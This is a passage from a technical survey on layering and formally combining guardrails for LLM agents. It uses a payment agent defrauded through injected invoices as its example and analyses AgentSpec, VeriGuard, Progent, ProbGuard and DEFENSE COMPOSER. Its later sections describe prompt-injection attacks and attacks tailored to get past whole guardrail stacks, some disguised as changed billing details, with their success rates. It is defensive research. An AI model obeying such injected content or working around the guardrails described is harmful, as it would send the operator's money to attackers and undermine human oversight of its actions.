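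In Wang and colleagues' tests of AgentSpec, hand-written rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action by simulated robots, adding milliseconds of delay. Rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for the robots were right in about 96% of the cases they flagged, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. Since AgentSpec applies whatever rules it receives, o1's rules probably didn't describe the missed hazards.

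Agent-C enforces rules about the order of events while the model generates its output. According to Bensalem and colleagues, it translates these rules into logical constraints for an SMT solver, and agents followed the rules perfectly on retail and airline benchmarks.

### Proving a rule before using it

A rule written as program code can have bugs. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, try to remove them before the agent starts. A language model turns a written policy into a Python function, along with conditions that the function must meet. VeriGuard asks the user about ambiguities, runs automatic tests and passes the function to a program verifier, which tries to prove:

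{*C*_pre} *p* {*C*_post}

The proof must show that if the preconditions hold when function *p* starts, the postconditions hold when it ends. If the proof fails, the model revises the code. At runtime, the finished function checks each action the agent proposes.

The proof covers the function, but not the language-model steps on either side of it. A model wrote the conditions, so a person has to confirm that they express the policy. At runtime, another model call reads the agent's prompt and output and fills in the function's arguments. In an example from VeriGuard's own instructions, the text mentions an email to "Dona Jhonson" without giving an address, but the output lists dona@example.com as the recipient. The proven rule would then check an address that the model had guessed. For `pay`, the harness can avoid this step by copying the arguments directly from the call.

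No attack on Agent Security Bench succeeded against VeriGuard with any of four agent models. None succeeded against a neural guardrail either, a language model that Miculicich and colleagues gave the same input and asked for a verdict. But under attack, the agent using Claude Sonnet 4 finished 85.1% of its tasks with VeriGuard and 68.3% with the neural guardrail. VeriGuard's response to violations may explain part of this gap. It blocks the offending tool call and asks the agent to replan. When the team had it stop the whole task instead, task success fell to zero. The formal proof made no visible difference to the attack success rate, which was already zero before that step.

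So the case for a symbolic guardrail can't rest on such scores alone, because a score of zero covers only the attacks in the test. A comparison of two account numbers is right for every pair, including those that no tester tried. An attacker also can't change its result by rewording an email, which can sway a model's judgement.

### Combining an allowlist with a spending cap

Suppose the company puts two rules on `pay`. An allowlist permits payments only to supplier accounts on file, and a cap limits the agent's payments to £6,000 a week. If every payment crosses a check that requires both, and both receive accurate data, the permitted payments are those that satisfy both rules:

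*A*(allowlist and cap) = *A*(allowlist) ∩ *A*(cap)

The software computes this intersection only if the developer writes the rules in the right form. Progent permits a call that matches any one "allow" rule, provided no "forbid" rule matches it. If one rule allows payments to listed accounts and another applies the simpler limit by allowing payments under £2,000, Progent will permit any payment that meets either condition, including the £1,840 fraud. The developer needs a single "allow" rule with both conditions, or a "forbid" rule for each limit. In FORGE, too, any denial overrides every permission.

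Layered policies can create the same problem. Progent can apply an organisation's general policy first and check the policy for the current task only if the general one neither allows nor forbids the call. A general rule that allows payments under £2,000 would therefore let such a payment through even if a task-level allowlist would have refused it. The combined policy can also allow more than the general policy alone, which refuses any call it doesn't mention, because the task policy may allow that call. Shi and colleagues write that this can't happen, but their own definitions contradict them. It is true that no lower layer can permit a call the general policy explicitly forbids.

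Even a correct combination relies on other stages. The allowlist depends on the supplier records being accurate, which is not safe to assume if the agent can edit them.

The cap works only if the ledger is complete. Say the ledger shows £3,900 for the week, but the bank has also made a £1,840 payment whose receipt got lost. When the agent proposes another £1,840, the total appears to be £5,740, so the cap allows it. The company has then spent £7,580. Two simultaneous payments can also exceed the cap if both checks read the ledger before either payment appears in it. The harness can prevent both problems by recording each amount before it sends the payment, and removing it only if the bank confirms that the payment failed.

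*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) expresses such dependencies as an assumption φ_A about the agent's environment, which includes other agents, and a guarantee φ_G. A session satisfies the contract when:

φ_A → φ_G

In logic, an implication with a false premise is true, so the payment agent can satisfy its contract while paying the attacker if another agent has corrupted the supplier records. A team that combines rules therefore has to identify which stage makes each assumption true. Here, a separate rule that only staff may change bank details could do this.

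Each rule limits the damage when the other fails. If a false account gets onto the list, the cap limits the loss to £6,000 a week. If the ledger is incomplete, any payments over the cap still go to the company's own suppliers. A stolen bank login defeats both rules, because payments made with it don't pass through `pay`.

### Whether hard rules make agents less useful

Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE improved task success on one benchmark and reduced it on another. On τ²-Bench, it raised average task success from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. Most of the gain came from tasks in which it had blocked something. On AgentDojo, an agent that received repeated reminders of the user's request completed 83.7% of its tasks, compared with 62.5% under FORGE's rules about the source of each argument and 33.2% under a policy modelled on FIDES. The FIDES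 figure is probably too low, because the test apparently left out FIDES's hidden variables. But both policies reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to below 1%.

The difference probably comes from how the rules relate to the task. On τ²-Bench, a correct answer must follow the airline's refund policy, so blocking a forbidden refund helps the agent succeed. Many AgentDojo tasks require the agent to act on outside text, which the rules restrict. The invoice agent could have either kind of rule. A rule that the account must match the supplier's record should interfere little with its work, because the agent can satisfy it using the company's own data. A rule against any payment after reading outside email would stop the agent from doing its job.

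Dantas and colleagues report much worse results on τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Guardrails blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and it conflicts with the gains on τ²-Bench, but it is a good reason to count tasks completed both safely and correctly as well as blocked actions.

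The complaint that rules miss meaning is better supported, since no kind of rule worked for about a quarter of the requirements in the Carnegie Mellon study. A developer can have a model supply the missing judgement as an input, such as whether a customer has asked for compensation, but the rule is then only as reliable as that model. It is safer to add a neural guardrail that can refuse calls but can't overrule a refusal by the rules. The guardrail may block some genuine payments, but even if an attacker fools it completely, the account check still applies.

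## Calculating what a stack of guardrails guarantees

The guarantees of the supplier allowlist and the weekly cap are easy to combine because each is an exact rule about the same payment. It is harder to work out what a stack guarantees when it includes classifiers or spreads its checks over several stages. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) says that point defences "rarely compose" and lists compositional security as an open research problem. In one of its examples, about privacy, a defence against a model memorising its training data doesn't stop the retrieval system from showing users documents they have no right to see.

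The calculation depends on whether the guardrails are redundant or complementary. Redundant guardrails check for the same hazard, so harm gets through only if they all miss it. An email scanner, a language model that reviews payments and the account lookup are redundant against invoice fraud. Complementary guardrails protect different properties, so a run is safe only if they all hold. The £2,000 limit, the account lookup and the check for duplicate payments are complementary, because even a perfect lookup wouldn't stop the company from paying the same invoice twice. The account lookup appears in both examples, so a team has to do the calculation for each hazard or set of properties rather than for each guardrail.

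### When harm needs every layer to miss

Suppose three redundant checks each miss 10% of fraudulent payments. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by one check makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely, the share that passes all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the checks all miss the same payments, the second and third add nothing and 10% get through. Testing each check separately can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because each check misses 10% in both cases.

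Using separate software for each check isn't enough to make the misses independent, because some frauds are harder to detect than others. Say each check misses 2.5% of the easy cases, which make up 80% of the total, and 40% of the hard ones. Its overall miss rate is still 10%. But even if the checks err independently within each group, the share that passes all three is:

0.8 × 0.025³ + 0.2 × 0.4³ ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%

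That is 13 times the figure for full independence. All these figures also depend on every payment reaching the checks. If 5% of fraudulent payments bypass them, for instance through a script with its own bank login, the overall miss rate is 0.05 plus 0.95 times the joint miss rate of the checks.

| How the misses overlap | Fraud that passes all three checks | Total if 5% of fraud bypasses the checks |
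| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Independent within easy and hard cases | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| Identical | 10% | 14.5% |

If the checks miss independently, nearly all of the remaining 5.1% comes from the bypass. Adding a fourth check of the same quality would lower the total by less than 0.1 percentage points, while closing the bypass would reduce it to 0.1%.

False alarms add up in the other direction. If any check can block a payment, a genuine payment has to pass all three. With a false positive rate of 2% each and independent errors, the stack blocks:

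1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059, or 5.9%

A company that makes 1,000 genuine payments a month would therefore have 59 of them held, compared with 20 under a single check. If the false alarms all fell on the same payments, the total would stay at 20. Overlap between the checks' errors therefore reduces the number of payments held by mistake but increases the number of misses.

A team could instead block a payment only when at least two of the three checks flag it. With independent errors, this reduces false alarms to about 0.1% but raises the joint miss rate from 0.1% to 2.8%. It would also let a payment through when the account lookup flags it but both classifiers miss it, so exact rules should block payments on their own and not count as votes.

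### Whether the holes in the layers differ

The Swiss cheese model assumes that the holes in different layers rarely line up. Software engineers have tested a similar assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes Knight and Leveson's comparison of programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. The paper also cites a recent study of AI-written code by Nogueira and colleagues, covering 224 problems and twelve models. Combining programs from five models by majority vote gave less than half of the reliability gain that independence predicts.

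*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* directly measured how often two agents failed the same task. In each test, one agent handed its work to another on a retail or financial task, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist. Ordinary code scored the results. When both agents ran the same small model, mistral-small-24b, the first failed 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the second failed 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both failed 90.0%.

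Replacing the second agent's model with one from a different vendor reduced this overlap to 79.5%. Once the models differed, it made no consistent difference whether they came from the same vendor. Some of the overlap probably comes from the handoff, since the second agent works from the first one's output. But two copies of the same model still had an overlap of about 83% when neither saw the other's work.

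These agents were doing tasks, not guarding them, and they failed far more often than a usable guardrail would, so the 90% figure shouldn't be used directly in a calculation about guardrails. But the overlap persists with a better model. When grok-4.5 replaced the first agent, it failed only 1.7% of tasks. It and the second agent both failed on 33 of 1,901 tasks, compared with about two if their failures were independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a related finding that models from different vendors agree with each other in most cases where both are wrong.

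Attackers make the problem worse because they choose the inputs. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that if testers develop a separate attack against each layer, the layers' errors are no longer measured on the same input. Such a test can show that every layer can be bypassed, but not whether a single email would get past all of them. An attacker who finds an email that does can send it again, so an average miss rate of 0.1% then offers little reassurance.

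For the invoice agent, giving the guardrails different evidence is the more promising way to keep them from failing together. Three language models that read the same email may well all accept it, even if different developers built them, but the account lookup uses the supplier records instead. If the other checks use those records too, a false entry could defeat them all.

### When safety needs every layer to hold

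Suppose the amount limit, the account lookup and the duplicate check each work correctly on 99% of payments. At worst, they fail on different payments, and 97% of payments satisfy all three requirements. At best, they fail on the same payments, and 99% satisfy all three. If the failures are independent, the share is 0.99³, or about 97.03%.

Whether the guardrails fail independently therefore hardly matters here. The cautious figure differs by 0.03 percentage points from the one that assumes independence, whereas for the redundant checks the two differed by a factor of 100. A team with reliable complementary guardrails can add up their failure rates without assuming anything about overlap.

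Overlap also helps a complementary stack, because failures that coincide spoil fewer payments. If a task requires both of the agents with the same model to succeed, multiplying their success rates gives 38.1%, but they both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* advises against multiplying reliabilities across components that share a model, but its proof supports a warning only about redundant components. When their failures tend to coincide, multiplying their failure rates gives a combined failure rate that is too low. When all the components have to work, the same tendency means that multiplying their success rates underestimates the stack's reliability, which is the safer error.

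Complementary guardrails often depend on each other, and assume-guarantee contracts make these dependencies explicit. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* gives the example of a refund agent, with the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data and the guarantee that the agent pays refunds only within the authorised limit. If another component's contract guarantees valid data, the two contracts form a chain.

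Bensalem and colleagues build such a chain for their care-home robot:

1. The user layer assumes that an authorised caregiver made the request. It guarantees a plan that visits only authorised rooms and breaks no policy.
2. The operational layer assumes such a plan. It guarantees that the robot acts only in certified conditions and below a set speed.
3. The functional layer assumes those conditions and that speed limit. It guarantees that the robot doesn't collide with anything or use too much force.

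Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. The first assumption has to come from outside the chain, for example from a login system. The chain shows that the layers fit together, but each guarantee holds only with some probability because a language model may have produced or checked the plan.

### Four expressions for the robot's safety

Let *p*_U, *p*_O and *p*_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold in a run, and let *F*_U, *F*_O and *F*_F be the corresponding failures. A run is safe if all three guarantees hold. Bensalem and colleagues give four expressions for the probability of this:

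(1) Pr(safe) ≥ *p*_U + *p*_O + *p*_F − 2

(2) Pr(safe) ≥ *p*_U + *p*_O + *p*_F − 2 + Pr(*F*_U ∩ *F*_O) + Pr(*F*_U ∩ *F*_F) + Pr(*F*_O ∩ *F*_F)

(3) Pr(safe) = 1 − Pr(*F*_U ∪ *F*_O ∪ *F*_F)

(4) Pr(safe) = *p*_U × *p*_O|U × *p*_F|OU

The first uses only the three separate (marginal) probabilities and assumes the worst case, in which no two layers fail in the same run. The second adds the rates at which pairs of layers fail together. The third subtracts the probability that at least one layer fails. The fourth is the chain rule, where *p*_O|U is the probability that the operational guarantee holds in runs where the user guarantee holds, and *p*_F|OU is the probability that the functional guarantee holds in runs where both of the others hold.

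In their example, Bensalem and colleagues set the marginal probabilities at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92. They assume the user layer removes some plans that would have caused trouble later, such as visits during rest hours, so they raise the two conditional probabilities to 0.94 and 0.96. They also assume that each pair of layers fails together in 2% of runs and that all three fail together in 0.4%.

| Calculation | Result | What the result is |
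| --- | --- | --- |
| Expression 1, marginals only | 0.770 | A valid lower bound |
| Product of the marginals | 0.787 | Exact if the layers fail independently |
| Expression 2, with all three pairs | 0.830 | An upper bound, although the paper presents it as a lower bound |
| Expression 2, with only two pairs | 0.810 | A valid lower bound |
| Expression 3 | 0.826 | Exact for the assumed rates of joint failure |
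| Expression 4, the chain rule | 0.857 | Exact for the assumed conditional probabilities |

In the paper's table of results, the supposed lower bound of 0.830 is higher than the exact value of 0.826. The two exact expressions also give different answers, 0.826 and 0.857, for the same probability.

### The error in the second expression

If three layers each hold in 90% of runs and all fail in the same 10%, the system is safe in 90% of runs. Expression 2 gives 2.7 − 2 + 0.3 = 1, which would guarantee safety in every run.

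The expression goes wrong when all three layers fail together. Adding the three failure rates counts such a run three times. It should count once, so the calculation has to take off two of those counts. Expression 2 takes off three, one for each pair of layers, and the run disappears from the total. The correct formula puts it back:

Pr(safe) = *p*_U + *p*_O + *p*_F − 2 + (the three pairwise rates) − Pr(*F*_U ∩ *F*_O ∩ *F*_F)

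Expression 2 is therefore an upper bound, and it is exact only if the three layers never all fail in the same run. A valid lower bound adds only two of the pairwise rates, preferably the two largest. With the paper's pairwise rate of 2%, the lower bound is 0.77 + 0.04 = 0.81. So if the marginals and pairwise rates are right, the robot is safe in 81% to 83% of runs.

The chain-rule result of 0.857 lies outside that range because its inputs contradict the 2% rate. In 100 runs, the operational layer fails in 10, and the user layer also fails in 2 of those. The user layer holds in 95 runs, and the operational layer fails in 8 of them and holds in 87. The conditional probability is therefore 87/95, or about 0.916, rather than 0.94. A value of 0.94 would require both layers to fail together in 4.3% of runs. The user layer fails in only 5% of runs, so the operational layer would have to fail in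 86% of those.

The supposed benefit of filtering and the rate of joint failure describe the same overlap, so a team can't choose values for them independently. Bensalem and colleagues also warn that a higher rate of joint failure makes expression 2 look better while the true risk rises. This warning would be right for redundant layers, but the risk as they define it falls when joint failures increase and the marginals stay fixed. If each pair fails together in 3% of runs instead of 2%, the correct range moves up to between 83% and 86%. More runs do have several failures at once, which may cause worse accidents, but under the paper's measure a run with one failure is as unsafe as a run with three.

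These errors don't affect the first expression or the chain rule itself. A team can safely use 0.77 if it trusts the three marginals.

### What each probability has to measure

Bensalem and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and base them loosely on published results, some of which measure different quantities. They base the operational layer's figure on a finding that language models fail to detect 12.24% of requests outside their assigned domain. That is a share of out-of-domain requests, whereas *p*_O refers to all runs. If one run in ten takes place outside the certified conditions and the layer misses 12% of those, its guarantee fails in about 1.2% of runs, so *p*_O would be almost 0.99, well above the paper's 0.90.

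For the invoice agent, too, the team must multiply a 10% miss rate on fraudulent payments by the share of payments that are fraudulent before putting it into a formula for complementary guardrails. That share may be tiny in an ordinary month and much larger once an attacker has noticed the agent.

A layer's test results may also be conditional on its assumption. If developers test the account lookup only with correct supplier records, they learn how often it works when the records are correct. That rate belongs in the chain rule, because using it in expression 1 would leave out every run with a false record.

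Bensalem and colleagues further claim that strengthening one layer can't make up for a gap in another, but this is true only of large gaps. In their example, the operational layer drops from 0.90 to 0.75, which lowers the marginal bound from 0.77 to 0.62. Raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings the bound back only to 0.73, and no further improvement to them could restore it to 0.77, because a complementary stack can't be safer than its weakest layer. If the operational layer instead falls only to 0.88 and the user layer rises to 0.99, the bound increases from 0.77 to 0.79.

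### Certificates from measured failures

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, takes another approach to contracts, with limits on an agent's behaviour over a whole session. Hard constraints must never break. Soft constraints may break if the agent recovers in time. An agent satisfies its contract with parameters (*p*, δ, *k*) if two things are true:

- with probability at least *p*, it breaks no hard constraint during the session;
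- with probability at least *p*, whenever it deviates from the soft constraints by more than δ, it returns within *k* steps.

For the invoice agent, "pay only accounts on file" would be a hard constraint. "Report every held invoice" could be a soft one, because the agent can still correct an incomplete report. (Bensalem and colleagues describe δ as a confidence level, but in the definition it is the size of a tolerable deviation.)

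To certify a chain of two agents, the original framework multiplies their probabilities of success by the probability of a correct handoff. This requires the second agent's success to be independent of the first's once the handoff is correct. The follow-up tests that assumption, rejects it and replaces the multiplication with a search. The search finds the lowest probability that every component works, across all distributions over patterns of success and failure that fit the measured data. For the robot's marginals and pairwise rates, that minimum is 0.81.

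The guaranteed minimum depends heavily on what the team has measured. If four components each work 75% of the time and the team doesn't know how their failures overlap, the guaranteed minimum for all four working at once is zero. In real data from four agents on 717 tasks, the minimum was 24.6% using pairwise results and 41.2% after adding results for groups of three. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks.

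When a team can run the whole stack on the same tasks, it should measure how often everything works. For these 717 tasks, an ordinary 95% confidence bound on that rate is about 50%, clearly better than 41.2%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* also puts direct observation first. The search is meant for cases where nobody has run the full combination, for instance because different suppliers have each tested only some of the stages together.

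Fitting a standard statistical model of the overlap is riskier. The paper constructs a case where the model fits all the individual and pairwise rates but overestimates how often three components work together. With 250 samples, the model's lower bound was at or below the true value in 36% of trials, though it should have been in 95%. With 2,000 samples, the share fell to 1%, because the extra data made the bound more precise around the wrong number.

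The paper also offers a certificate for teams that check their results continually and stop testing once the results look good. It works like a bet against the claim that the system succeeds at most 80% of the time. In one version, the score starts at 1, and each success multiplies it by 1.125 and each failure by 0.5. The team can certify the system once the score reaches 20, which takes 26 successes if there are no failures and more if there are any. If the chance of success on each run never exceeds 80%, regardless of earlier results, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

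### Dependent traces, shared models and drift

All these calculations need data, and Bensalem and colleagues name several obstacles to getting it. First, an agent's steps aren't independent samples, so standard sample-size formulas don't apply directly. Each step depends on the earlier conversation, and one misreading of an email can affect every later payment. Statisticians have methods for some kinds of dependence, but according to Bensalem and colleagues, nobody has yet extended them to runs of varying length that pass through several different layers.

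Confirming a low miss rate takes many tests, even when the test cases are independent. To show with 95% confidence that a redundant stack misses no more than 0.1% of fraudulent payments, a team would need to test about 3,000 fraudulent payments without a single miss. If those payments are variations on 30 basic frauds, they may provide little more information than the 30 originals. Assuming that the guardrails miss payments independently is tempting because a team could then multiply three 10% miss rates to get the same 0.1% after far less testing.

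A second obstacle is that several layers may use the same language model and so share its failures. Bensalem and colleagues argue that shared failures make their bounds too cautious but still valid. This is true for complementary layers, except in the case of expression 2. They suggest using different language models for different layers and basing the functional layer on a separate model of the robot's motion. Different language models may still share failures, since their training data overlap and all the layers process the same plan.

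The third is drift. If a company replaces its language model, the contracts stay the same, but the company needs to measure their probabilities again. The invoices can also change, for example when the company takes on suppliers in another country. A certificate covers only the tasks, models and arrangement of components in the test. This includes the betting certificate, which stays in force once issued and did so through 340 failures in a row in one of the paper's tests. It is evidence that the success rate was above 80% at some point, and a team needs separate monitoring to learn whether it still is.

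In an ordinary contract, a broken assumption voids the guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues propose "robust" contracts, in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. This requires measuring the size of the violation, which is easy for a robot's speed, but they acknowledge that no suitable measure exists yet for the meaning of language. It also isn't clear how the idea would help with payments, because an account number with one wrong digit may belong to somebody else.

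### Predicting a violation during a run

A certificate describes average performance. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, a system formerly called Pro2Guard, instead estimate the risk from the agent's current situation. In their example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard works in four steps:

1. Developers choose yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
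2. The system counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. If the stove was off with the robot in the kitchen 184 times, and the stove came on next in 31 of them, the estimated probability is about 17%.
3. During a new run, it uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the robot will stay safe from its current state onwards.
4. If this chance falls below a threshold, the system intervenes.

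Each probability in the calculation depends on the current state, so the steps aren't treated as independent. But the calculation assumes that the state contains everything relevant from the past. If the invoice agent's state recorded only "payment proposed", the calculation would assign the same risk to a payment to an account on file and a payment to an account from a suspicious email.

Given enough data, ProbGuard guarantees that its estimate is within a chosen distance of the true probability, at a chosen confidence level. In driving tests, it warned of traffic violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead at a threshold that produced no false alarms. But the tests had only 30 recorded runs per scenario, which Wang, Poskitt and colleagues say is well below what the guarantee requires. The results are therefore evidence that the warnings are useful, but they don't certify the estimates.

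In household tasks, adding a warning that the agent could ignore to its prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original task completion. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. The formal guarantee covers neither reduction, because the system learns its probabilities in advance and doesn't update them when warnings change the agent's behaviour.

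Prediction is most useful when danger builds over several steps, as with an unattended stove. A fraudulent payment takes one call, and comparing two account numbers is simpler and more reliable than predicting whether they will match.

### Combining constraints without a probability

Some requirements apply to a whole conversation and are hard to express as yes-or-no facts. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes systems that drift into an unsuitable role even though each reply seems acceptable. A tutor might become too advanced over many turns, or a support agent might start giving medical advice.

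Ramnauth and colleagues borrow from robotics the idea of a separate supervisor that can override a controller. In their Grounded Observer framework, a base model generates a candidate reply and an observer model checks it against a set of constraints, taking the interaction so far into account. The observer can filter the reply, prompt the base model for a new one or redirect the conversation. Developers can add or remove constraints without retraining the base model. The researchers have used the framework for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools.

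An acceptable reply has to satisfy every constraint, so two that conflict may leave no acceptable reply. If a single observer judges every constraint, its mistakes will probably overlap, for example when it misreads a person's mood. The framework gives no probability that a conversation stays within its limits. Ramnauth and colleagues say it can't provide absolute formal guarantees, because the observer may misjudge the state of the conversation and social norms are hard to turn into exact tests.

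## Testing guardrails in combination

The formulas for combining miss rates treat each guardrail's error rate as fixed. But in a running agent, one guardrail may rewrite the text that the next one reads, so the rates a team measured separately may not apply. The team has to run the guardrails together to find out whether they do.

### The official advice on layers

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from three other countries, recommends "defence in depth", the principle behind the Swiss cheese model. It advises placing controls wherever information enters or leaves the agent and using different kinds of guardrails, from rule-based filters to specialised machine-learning models.

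One of its scenarios involves a procurement agent with broad access to email and financial systems. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments without triggering an alert. A company whose only guardrail was an email scanner would probably miss this attack.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, an NCSC technical director, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He puts the most weight on deterministic limits on what the agent can do, followed by techniques that make injection harder and monitoring for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still experimenting. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use of a language model. Similar NCSC advice from August 2026, quoted by the technology news site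 DIGIT, tells organisations not to rely on prompting alone and to add technical and operational controls.

OWASP (2026), an open-source security community, published a new edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes be fooled and placing enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do.

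All this is sensible in principle, but it leaves open how much protection each extra layer adds and what drawbacks it has. The joint guidance warns that tightly coupled components can fail because of unnoticed incompatibilities. This warning is about agents in general, but it applies to guardrails too.

### Sixty-six configurations

*DEFENSE COMPOSER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how 13 published guardrails against indirect prompt injection work in combination. Nine of them alter or filter the text that the model reads, two limit or check tool calls, and two clean the results that tools return. Choosing one to four of the 13 in any order gives 19,045 possible stacks. The team picked five stacks of four guardrails and tested each one, along with every subset of it in the same order. After removing duplicates, this gave 13 single guardrails, 27 pairs, 20 triples and 5 stacks of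 four, for a total of 66 configurations including the unprotected agent.

The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and worked on AgentDojo's banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. Each configuration had 40 benign runs and 240 attacked runs, 40 for each of six wordings of the injected instruction. Follow-up tests brought the total from 18,480 runs to 26,222.

| Guardrails | Benign tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Attacked runs with a possible outside change | Tokens used, relative to no guardrails |
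| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% | 53.9% | 1.00 |
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% | 0.60 |
| TaskShield, CommandSans | 50.0% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 3.03 |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield, CommandSans | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.14 |

Delimiters puts boundary marks around tool results, Spotlighting marks untrusted text, CommandSans removes text that looks like a command, and PromptArmor neutralises suspicious passages. ToolFilter limits which tools the agent can use, and TaskShield checks proposed tool calls. A "possible outside change" means that the attack succeeded or the agent made any call that can alter something outside itself, even if the user wanted that call.

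Delimiters and ToolFilter worked well together, but the 77.5% is probably too high. Chen and colleagues picked this pair from many configurations, and the best of many results is usually partly due to luck. They later added 40 tasks, and the combined totals imply that the pair completed 62.5% of these and the unprotected agent 77.5%. The gap was also 15 percentage points on two other models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The security result held up better, with about 2 successful attacks in 480 runs.

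Most pairs offered a worse trade-off, with the second guardrail adding little security and making the agent much less useful. Thirteen pairs combined a text guardrail with one that limits or checks tool calls. On average, such a pair let through 0.5 percentage points fewer attacks than its more secure member alone, but completed 16 points fewer benign tasks than whichever member completed more. For 13 pairs of text guardrails, the average security gain was 0.3 points and the average drop in benign tasks completed was 19.8 points.

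### Why a broken agent looks secure

An injected instruction can succeed only if the agent can still act. With the four-guardrail stack, the agent made no call that could change anything outside itself in any of the 240 attacked runs. An agent that never makes such calls would not pay attackers, but it would also fail to make legitimate payments to suppliers.

Across the whole experiment, thirteen configurations had no successful attacks, but none of them completed more than 60% of benign tasks, and seven completed 20% or less. Ranking configurations only by attack success would put these thirteen at the top.

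With only one of the four guardrails active, the agent completed between 57.5% and 72.5% of benign tasks, but with all four it completed only 2 of 40. If the failures each guardrail adds were independent, it should have completed about 40%, or 16 tasks, with the full stack. Removing CommandSans from the full stack raised completion to 57.5%, and removing TaskShield instead raised it to 52.5%. Completion was 22.5% or lower when either of the other two was removed. Testing only the single guardrails and the full stack would not have revealed these differences.

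The size of the collapse also depends on the model. With the same stack, Qwen-Max completed 47.5% of benign tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 50.0%. With Gemini, the most common visible symptom was a malformed tool call, so a model that follows the required format more reliably may handle altered text better. The 5.0% result shows how far completion can fall, but it is a poor estimate of how much four guardrails normally reduce it.

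### When combinations help

Guardrails can also improve each other's performance. Delimiters alone let through 11.2% of attacks, and ToolFilter alone let through 4.2%. If they worked independently, about 3.5% of attacks should get past both, but only 0.4% did. Adding Delimiters to ToolFilter also raised the completion rate for benign tasks from 52.5% to 77.5%, which Chen and colleagues don't explain.

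ToolFilter worked badly with another defence, MELON, which changes how the agent runs. The agent completed 50.0% of benign tasks with MELON alone and 25.0% with both. No attack succeeded in either case, so adding ToolFilter only made the agent less useful here.

One team designed the layers of Oracle's *MAS-Guard*, the system with separate checks inside and between agents, to work together. Most of the guardrails in Chen and colleagues' stacks come from different developers and have no such common design. Against attacks that spread between agents, *MAS-Guard*'s three layers together did almost exactly as well as their separate results would predict if they failed independently. Across all its benchmarks, they let through 4.8% of attacks, slightly better than the predicted rate of about 6%.

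### Attacks designed for the whole stack

The attacks so far were standard benchmark attacks, worded the same for every configuration. Chen and colleagues also designed attacks for three complete stacks, tailored to each stack's guardrails and their order. They ran 100 attacks per stack and replayed them against an unprotected agent.

| Guardrails | Success of standard attacks | Success of tailored attacks | Same tailored attacks without guardrails |
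| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delimiters, ToolFilter | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| TaskShield, CommandSans | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| All four in the larger stack | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

The four-guardrail stack showed no advantage over the lighter pair, although it made the agent nearly useless. The two may still differ in security, because each stack faced different attacks and, with 8 successes in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 4% and 15%.

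In a smaller test, a language model searched for attacks, with feedback and up to five attempts per task. It beat each stack in one of the 8 or 10 tasks tried. Many of its attacks looked like ordinary data, such as changed billing details, and contained no obvious command. The attack that beat the four-guardrail stack failed against the unprotected agent, so the guardrails' changes to the text may have helped it.

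The search used only tasks that all three stacks could complete without an attack, and the team found ten for the four-guardrail stack. This is hard to reconcile with the main tests, where that stack completed only 5 of 80 benign tasks. In the search, it also completed 9 of the 10 tasks while under attack. The stack may have run under different conditions in the search, or its results may vary a lot between runs. Either way, its adaptive results deserve less confidence than those for the lighter pair.

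### How guardrails interfere with each other

Three of the researchers compared each of the four-guardrail stack's 38 failed benign runs with runs of the same task under single guardrails and smaller stacks. In six, a single guardrail caused the same failure on its own. In 18, the failure appeared only when the guardrails' restrictions combined, and in 12, one guardrail had changed or removed information that another part of the agent needed later. The cause of the other two was unclear. Interactions therefore caused 30 of the 38 failures, or 79%.

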